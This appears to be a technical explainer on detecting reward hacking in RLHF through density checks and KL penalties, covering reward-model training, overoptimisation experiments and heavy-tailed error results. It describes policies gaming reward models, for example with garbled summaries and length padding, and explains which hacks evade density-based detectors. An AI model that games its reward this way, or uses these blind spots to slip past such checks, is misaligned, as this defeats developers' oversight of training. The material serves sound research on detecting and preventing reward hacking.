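# Density checks on reward models as detectors of reward hacking

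## What a density check on a reward model does

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of an AI system, usually a piece of text, a single number estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers build one because human judgement is slow and expensive. They fit the network to tens of thousands of human comparisons and can then use it to score any number of new outputs. They then train a language model to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Its well-known weakness is that the language model can learn to produce outputs that score highly without being any good.

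A density check tries to catch reward hacking by estimating how likely an output is under data the developer already knows. If the reward model gives a very high score to a text unlike anything in that data, the developer has a reason to doubt the score. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on how the score came about.

### From comparisons to a score

Labellers see several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, rather than supplying the numbers themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

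The Bradley-Terry model turns pairs into scores. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r can take any value, and the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x becomes

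P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected. A pair in which the preferred response leads by three points adds about 0.05 to the loss before averaging; a pair in which it trails by three adds about 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

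The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimate approaches the true reward only up to an additive constant, so more data does not determine the offset. The InstructGPT team set it by hand, so that demonstrations written by labellers scored zero on average. This freedom also complicates any attempt to read an energy off the scores. A raw reward of 7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other responses to the same prompt receive.

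The loss also has no term for how familiar an input is. The network returns a number for any string, and the number for a string unlike all the training examples looks like any other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) states that reward models cannot signal when their predictions are unreliable. A density check is meant to supply that signal from outside the model.

### Why optimisation ends up at the errors

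A reward model can come close to a human judge on material like its training data. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model using only comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

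These averages describe outputs that were not selected for their scores, but training selects for high-scoring outputs from the policy, the model being trained to earn reward. A simple model of this selection treats the score as true quality plus an error, with the two independent and normally distributed. Among outputs that score a given amount above average, error then accounts for an average of V_e / (V_e + V_q) of the excess, where V_e and V_q are the variances of error and quality. If the variances are equal, error makes up half of the excess. If the standard deviation of the error is three times that of quality in a region where the reward model has seen few examples, error makes up nine tenths. This requires no intention to cheat, because a search for the highest scores will find large positive errors where they exist, and they are most common where the training data were thin.

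Real training runs seem to follow the same pattern, though less neatly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation pushes the policy into low-density regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the problem worsens as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training distribution.

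A single inaccurate score can harm training. Some training methods compare each output's score with the average for a group of outputs for the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example in which one spuriously high score raises the group's average to 9.0. The high-quality response then counts as below average and receives a training signal of −0.15, while the response with the spurious score receives +1.66, so the update makes the policy more likely to produce responses like the one that was wrongly scored.

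*Reward hacking* is getting a high score from the reward model (the proxy reward) without the quality that the score was meant to measure. *Reward overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. An output is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike the data that a model was trained on or that a check was fitted to.

Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy that they had optimised far too hard against an early reward model. For one Reddit post, the human-written summary says only that a 28-year-old man in San Jose wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with three question marks and a complaint about fitness, and ends in an abusive plea for a change of policy. Its summary of a post about a broken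 fridge is much the same, but mentions a landlord and ends with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. But words like "postponees" and "thoghtwise" rarely appear in people's summaries, so a model of how people summarise should assign them very low probability.

### Two numbers and four combinations

For a prompt x and an output y, a density check uses the reward r(x, y) and a measure of density. With a language model, the measure is the log-probability of the text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). Other checks use an energy, or a distance from known examples in a network's internal representation, and treat high energy or large distance as low density. Each check flags an output if its reward is above one threshold and its density is below another.

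The density threshold is easy to set in principle. One scores a held-out sample of the reference data and chooses a cut-off that only, say, 1% of the sample falls below. The reward threshold is harder to set, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary offset in the rewards for each prompt and so doesn't justify a single cut-off for all prompts. It is safer to judge whether a reward is high by how far it exceeds the rewards of typical responses to the same prompt.

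| Reward | Density | What tends to fall here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good answers of a familiar kind; hacks written in ordinary text | No flag |
| High | Low | Hacks like the gymnastics summary; good answers of an unfamiliar kind | Flag |
| Low | High | Familiar answers that people would dislike | No flag |
| Low | Low | Gibberish with no appeal to the reward model; good answers that it undervalues | No flag |

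Outputs with low reward need no flag, since training already moves the policy away from them. Giving an excellent output a low reward is a mistake, but it isn't reward hacking. The check can miss reward hacking in outputs with high reward and high density. For example, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards length. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy can collect undeserved reward from that bias by padding its summaries with a few unremarkable words, which a density check is unlikely to flag.

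The check uses reward as well as density because density alone is a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from policies trained on human feedback and measured how often labellers preferred the summary with the higher log-probability under the supervised model. They did so 50% of the time or less, no better than chance, while the reward models predicted the labellers' choice 62% of the time. A larger supervised model did not reliably do better. The check therefore uses density only to judge whether the reward model's score is likely to be reliable.

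A density check needs only examples of normal data, whereas some other detectors learn from examples of hacks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one policy to search for weaknesses in a frozen reward model and trains an auditor to recognise the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The auditor can't learn an exploit until it has been produced. A density check can in principle flag a new kind of hack, but it can't distinguish that hack from other unfamiliar data.

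### Familiar by comparison with what

A text is likely or unlikely only relative to a distribution. That distribution could be the reward model's training pairs, the outputs of the starting model (the language model before reinforcement learning), or text in general.

The training pairs are the most direct reference for a density check, because the reward model was trained only on the responses in them, both preferred and rejected, and extrapolates for anything else. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this reference and steers the policy away from responses that the data do not support, so that the reward model does not have to score them. The drawback is that a set of pairs does not provide a probability for new text, so someone has to fit a density model to it.

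As a language model, the starting model does provide probabilities, and the KL penalty, the most common safeguard in RLHF, relies on them. Stiennon and colleagues justify the penalty partly by saying that it keeps the policy's outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. This treats the starting model as a stand-in for the training pairs, and how good a stand-in it is depends on where the pairs came from. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of the supervised models, with some from later policies, so the starting model's distribution nearly matches that of the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew their pairs from a wider pool, which also included summaries by the original posters and outputs from various baselines and from the policy current at the time.

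General text is the loosest of the references. A language model pretrained only on internet text will assign high probability to fluent prose and low probability to "thoghtwise", regardless of what the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT recipe includes a distantly related term that rewards the policy for continuing to assign high probability to pretraining text. That term scores known text under the policy, whereas a density check would score the policy's text under a model of known text. It also had a different purpose, which was to repair performance losses on public language benchmarks.

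The same output can pass a check against one reference and fail a check against another. Suppose a policy answers a request for a summary with a limerick. A check against general text would probably pass it, because limericks are common enough there. A check against a starting model tuned on plain summaries would flag it, because that model would almost never write one. If no labeller ever compared a limerick with anything, a check against the labelled comparisons would flag it too. Both flags would be correct, because the reward model's score for the limerick would be a guess. A check against the starting model can also raise a false alarm. It would flag a clipped, wry style that the human posters used but the starting model seldom reproduces, even though labellers judged plenty of summaries in that style and the reward model's score for it is therefore based on evidence.

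The references diverge further over repeated rounds of training. The InstructGPT paper describes collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model on them and repeating. Each round adds more of the policy's recent habits to the training pairs, while the starting model doesn't change. A check based on the pairs therefore stops flagging behaviour that labellers have since judged, but a check based on the starting model keeps flagging it, and these unneeded flags could accumulate over several rounds.

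The training pairs are a better reference than the starting model for judging when to trust the reward model. The starting model is popular mainly because it is already available.

### Three things to do with the result

A developer can send flagged outputs to people for review, stop a training run when too many outputs look unfamiliar, or build the measure into the reward so that unfamiliar outputs score lower. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far an output lies from the starting model's outputs inside the reward model's internal representation. They use Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. Under an assumption about the shape of the data, this distance converts into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary output would lie at least that far out. They flag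 outputs with a p-value below 0.01 as reward hacking, use the share of flagged outputs during training to decide when to stop early, and subtract a distance-based penalty from the reward.

In general a penalty has the form

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·u(x, y),

where u is a measure of unfamiliarity and λ sets the rate of exchange. With λ at 0.1, ten more units of unfamiliarity cancel one point of reward. A penalty of this kind needs no threshold, and every output pays something. An original and correct answer pays too.

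The uses also differ in how much optimisation pressure they put on the measure. With a penalty, the policy trains directly on the measure and will drift towards whatever earns high reward while keeping u low. Wang and colleagues warn that diagnostics used as penalties or stopping signals come under optimisation pressure and can lose their meaning. Early stopping presumably applies less pressure, because the developer only uses the measure to pick a checkpoint where it still looked fine, and no training signal flows from it to the policy. Human review of finished outputs applies no pressure, as long as nobody feeds the verdicts back into training. A check that performs well in review could therefore still fail as a penalty.

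### Counting the false alarms

Most evaluations of a detector report two figures. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean outputs that the detector flags at a given threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean output. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how a detector will perform at a particular threshold.

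*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reward-hacking detectors, shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to the false positive rate at a given threshold. Its detectors are language models that read a transcript and estimate the probability of a hack, so they are not density checks, but both statistics apply to density checks in the same way. Across six models, AUROC ranged from 0.817 to 0.962, and false positive rates at a common threshold of 50% ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both had an AUROC of 0.960, but their false positive rates were 2.2% and 9.4% respectively, though Grok's figures leave out one of the six data sources.

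The benchmark also contains roughly as many hacks as clean outputs, and few training runs will have that balance for most of their length. If a detector catches 90% of hacks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean outputs, then on 10,000 outputs of which 1% are hacks, it will flag 90 hacks and 495 clean outputs, so only about 15% of its 585 flags will be correct. On a set with 5,000 hacks and 5,000 clean outputs, the same detector would raise 4,750 flags and about 95% would be correct, although its AUROC would be the same on both sets.

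The reward half of the test reduces false alarms. Suppose the reviewer looks only at the tenth of outputs with the highest reward, and 80 of the 100 hacks are among those 1,000. If the error rates stay the same, the density half now catches 72 hacks and raises 46 false alarms, so about 61% of the flagged outputs are hacks. The 20 hacks with lower rewards go unexamined, which may be acceptable because they also influence training less.

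False alarms matter less for early stopping than for review, because early stopping needs only a change in the total number of flags. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the same detector without the reward threshold raises about 59 flags when 1% of outputs are hacks and 135 when 10% are, a rise much too large to be sampling error. This comparison assumes that the false positive rate stays at 5%, but a policy that is improving without hacking also moves away from its starting model. If that movement raised the false positive rate to about 13%, the count would rise by the same amount with no new hacks.

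## The KL penalty and the experiments on overoptimisation

The KL penalty, which uses the starting model as its reference, is the oldest density check in language-model training. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) describes an early form, in which a sequence model trained on data serves as a prior and a second model learns to earn reward while staying close to the first. KL divergence, the quantity being penalised, has since become the usual measure of how far optimisation has gone, so the main experiments on overoptimisation report their results in terms of it.

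### From a density ratio to a penalty

Write π(y|x) for the probability of output y on prompt x under the policy, and π₀(y|x) for its probability under the starting model. The log density ratio of the output is

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

Like the log-probabilities, the ratio is a sum over tokens. If the policy gives every token of a 50-token answer twice the probability that the starting model gives it, the ratio is 50 × log 2, or about 35 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The average of the ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which can also be split another way:

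KL(π‖π₀) = average of −log π₀(y|x) − entropy of π.

The average of −log π₀ is a plain density check, which is large when the policy writes things that the starting model would seldom write. Entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are, and subtracting it gives a repetitive policy a larger penalty than a varied one. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the KL penalty both to keep outputs near what the reward model had seen and to encourage exploration and stop the policy from settling on a single kind of answer.

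Training with the penalty maximises

average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of a nat in points of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation: the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens as a difference of two log-probabilities.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

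π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log π* − β log π₀ + β log Z. Put that into the objective and the log π₀ terms cancel, which leaves, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

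The solution shows what the penalty can hold back. For two outputs to the same prompt,

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

Suppose the starting model writes a certain hack a million times less often than a certain good answer. The optimal policy writes the two equally often when the hack's reward is higher by β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. With β at 0.5, that gap is 6.9 points, which would be a gross error by the reward model. With β at 0.1, it is 1.4 points. At that gap, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer the hack 80% of the time, and a reward model can easily be that wrong about unfamiliar text. The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so the arbitrary offset for each prompt cancels out.

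*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an output with zero probability under the starting model would stay at zero. But language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty discourages strange outputs without ruling any out.

### What people thought of optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues provided early evidence that heavy optimisation lowers human-judged quality. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, varying β to get light or heavy optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest optimisation, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries, such as the gymnastics one.

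Each point on a curve like that takes many human judgements, and fitting a formula takes many points, so the next experiment of this kind used no human judges.

### A gold reward model in place of labellers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score throughout, at almost no cost.

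They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for validation. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and a second policy, used for comparison, had 6 billion. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and the policies had undergone supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The team set the average reward of the starting policy to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one. They used two optimisation methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with no KL penalty, and best-of-n.

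Best-of-n doesn't train a policy, but it does produce a new distribution of outputs, and its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given one. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the density ratio. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so

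KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 about 10. The divergence grows very slowly with n, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. If the starting model keeps giving the same few answers to a prompt, the real divergence is smaller.

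One question from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the process with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado and its winds full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000, the best answer called a pothole "a structural vulnerability". Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently fallible too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, but does not measure any gap between that model and what people want.

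### Where the curves peak

Individual questions give ragged results, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward as

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon·d) for best-of-n, and

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β are fitted, and they are unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which is also written β. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets the size of the loss that later overtakes it.

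The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
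| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain gone at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL there, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to predict. With α = 1, for example, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the best-of-n peak from 2.8 nats to 1.6, and the reinforcement learning peak from 106 nats to 20. A developer who slightly underestimates β and sets a KL budget from the formula could train far past the peak.

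Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another free parameter.

Larger proxies did better. The best-of-n coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning α could stay fixed while β fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped much more than repeated passes over the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to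 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693). The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Whether a density check can help depends on why the gold reward falls. If a proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, as in the simple model of selection by score, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but would never fall. For it to fall, the errors must have heavier tails, or the proxy must become less accurate as outputs move away from its training data. Gao and colleagues expected this loss of accuracy to be the main cause of the decline and to account for most of the β term. If they were right, a density check might catch the losses described by β. It would be of little use against ordinary noise on familiar outputs, which lowers α.

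### What happened when they added the penalty

In a separate set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them.

The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. An unpenalised run keeps moving away from the starting model until someone stops it, while a penalised run slows down and settles where the penalty for moving further would cancel the gain in proxy reward. Since both kinds of run traced the same curve of gold reward against KL, the size of the penalty determined only how far along the curve a run ended up.

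*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, for a suitable β, maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to maximising proxy reward within a fixed KL budget. Within that budget, the objective still favours the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the log density ratio contains no information about which part of that reward is error.

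*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) repeats the lesson that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold. The evidence for this is still narrow. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be sensitive to training settings, most of which they had left at the defaults. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, so even their "unpenalised" runs had some KL control. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

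### Later versions of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs to the responses in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems more robust than the logarithm in the formula.

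The original experiments never produced a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

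σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Both the KL divergence and the number of comparisons limit the possible gain. A policy that has moved K nats can have gained at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data carry information only about those, so no method can do better than picking the best of them. The best of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

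The K ceiling agrees with the early √K rise in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found. The M ceiling is discouraging because, with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies at most about 2.3 more nats of divergence, and any further movement relies on a reward that the data no longer support. The bound does not predict the fall in gold reward after the peak, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising against such an estimate does no harm on average.

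Their experiments use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the peak gold reward. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the gold model labelled without noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Plain log M did almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the tests could not distinguish between the two. Aouad and colleagues raised M by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the benefit of more data can't be separated from the benefit of more varied data. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses by exp(r/β), which imitates the optimum of the penalised objective, but they trained no policy, so it is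 unknown whether the rule holds under reinforcement learning.

### Distance from the wrong place

The main defect of the KL penalty is that it measures distance from the starting model. When that model poorly represents the reward model's training data, the penalty can punish safe changes to the policy and permit unsafe ones.

Suppose labellers have compared thousands of answers that open with a set phrase of ten tokens, and they like the phrase. The starting model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10%. A policy that always opens with the phrase has a divergence of 10 × log 10, or 23 nats, from the starting model, even though the reward model has excellent evidence about this change. Now suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers pad a thin argument with confident filler, and that the reward model overrates them. A policy that writes only such answers, in the same relative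 proportions as the starting model, has a divergence of log 20, or 3 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 points of reward for the harmless phrase and 0.3 for writing only padded answers.

*ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in longer training runs, where the reference was the best checkpoint so far. The penalty acts on outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but it doesn't directly penalise the policy for ceasing to produce good outputs. A policy can therefore narrow to a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already produced them. Raising β does little to fix this. At β = 1.0, a setting meant as a stress test, the penalty applied to all deviations alike, including useful ones.

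An extrapolation by Gao and colleagues shows how much the reference can matter. They considered what would happen if developers collected fresh comparisons and trained a new reward model k times along the way, with each round covering a distance d/k. Assuming that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the gold reward becomes

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·log d + β_RL·log k).

The gold reward then peaks at k times the original d, and so at k² times the KL divergence. With three rounds, a policy could reach nine times the KL divergence from the starting model before its gold reward began to fall. Nobody tested this, and it must break down for large k. But if it is even roughly right, gold reward can still be rising in one run and already falling in another at the same KL divergence, depending on where the reward model's data came from.

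Using the ratio as a detector after training has a further problem. At the optimum, the log density ratio equals r/β − log Z(x), so it ranks the outputs for a prompt in the same order as the reward does and provides no independent check on the reward. The output's log-probability under the starting model alone still provides one, because it does not depend on the reward.

### Why developers still use it

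The KL penalty requires no new labels or separately trained density model, only one more pass over text the policy has already produced. It also gives a signal at every token.

Korbak and colleagues make a stronger case for the KL penalty, one that does not depend on catching hacks. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. That would happen even with a perfect reward model, and it would ruin a system that has to be fluent and varied. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over a range of outputs. On this view, preserving the starting model's distribution is part of the goal, and protection against reward errors is a bonus.

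KL is also a usable gauge within a single set-up. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed method, gold reward peaked at a consistent KL, even across policies of different sizes. They advised against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress and still reached a higher peak gold reward.

Some recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty. The *Wasserstein* paper cites work from 2025 in which plain PPO improved reasoning without it, but the rewards came from fixed rules, not from a learned model of human preferences. The penalty was meant to limit the effect of errors in a learned reward model, so this result is little evidence about whether RLHF can do without it. The same paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting the faults.

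Other developers keep the penalty but change its reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after i rounds would be proportional to π₀·exp(i·r/β), the same as if the developer had kept the original reference π₀ and lowered the penalty coefficient from β to β/i. In the experiments, lowering the coefficient during training worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a lower coefficient alone does not do. The gain depends on that region being good, because after a reset the penalty no longer counts how far the policy has already moved, even if it moved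 towards a hack.

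## What a limit on the density ratio can guarantee

A policy can stay close to its starting model on average and still give a few outputs millions of times their original probability. Whether closeness guarantees anything therefore depends on how the penalty treats large density ratios and what kind of errors the reward model makes.

### One rare output, two penalties

Suppose the starting model writes a certain output y with probability 10⁻⁹, and the reward model mistakenly gives y a score of 10,000. All other outputs average zero. A new policy copies the starting model 99% of the time and writes y the other 1% of the time. Its mean proxy reward is

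0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100.

Under this policy y has a density ratio of 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷, and every other output has a ratio of 0.99. The average log ratio gives the KL divergence:

KL = 0.01 × log(10⁷) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratios themselves and subtracts one:

χ² = 0.01 × 10⁷ + 0.99 × 0.99 − 1 ≈ 100,000.

With a coefficient of 0.1 points per unit of divergence, the KL penalty subtracts 0.015 points from a gain of 100, while the chi-squared penalty subtracts 10,000. The KL penalty would not even stop the policy from writing y every time, since the divergence would then be log(10⁹) = 20.7 nats, a penalty of 2.1 points against a gain of 10,000. Under the chi-squared penalty, the policy does best by writing y in about one output in 20,000, which gains 0.5 points and incurs a penalty of 0.25.

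### Heavy tails and light tails

The example belongs to a general pattern. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. If the proxy rewards of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting model, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target.

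The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and leave their relative proportions alone. Those outputs add about c or more to the mean reward. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/F(t)),

where F(t) is the starting model's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises and the gain stays at c. With an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the cost settles at a constant.

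The output y corresponds to t = 10,000 and c = 100. Suppose the tail follows a power law and also contains an output with a reward of 1,000,000 and a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Putting 0.01% of the policy on that output again adds 100 points to the average reward, but increases the KL divergence by only 0.002 nats. If the tail were exponential, an output with that reward would be so rare that the same gain would increase the KL divergence by 0.21 nats.

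Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. Proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while quality barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. These results don't require error and quality to be independent.

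If true quality V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. For example, if V and X are normally distributed and the penalty weight is β, the optimal policy raises mean quality by Var(V)/β and mean error by Var(X)/β.

A weaker condition, such as an error that averages zero at every level of quality, isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality has a standard normal distribution and the error has a variance of 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then picks out outputs of middling quality with large errors. (The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0; it is in fact 1, the top of the middle band, but either way it stops rising.)

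The difference between heavy and light tails also matters for methods that don't limit KL. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only the starting model's outputs that score above a threshold, which is roughly what best-of-n does. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs kept returns to the starting average as the threshold rises. This is because the score is the sum of quality and error, and a very high score usually comes from an extreme error, which is almost no evidence about quality.

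### The tails of two real reward models

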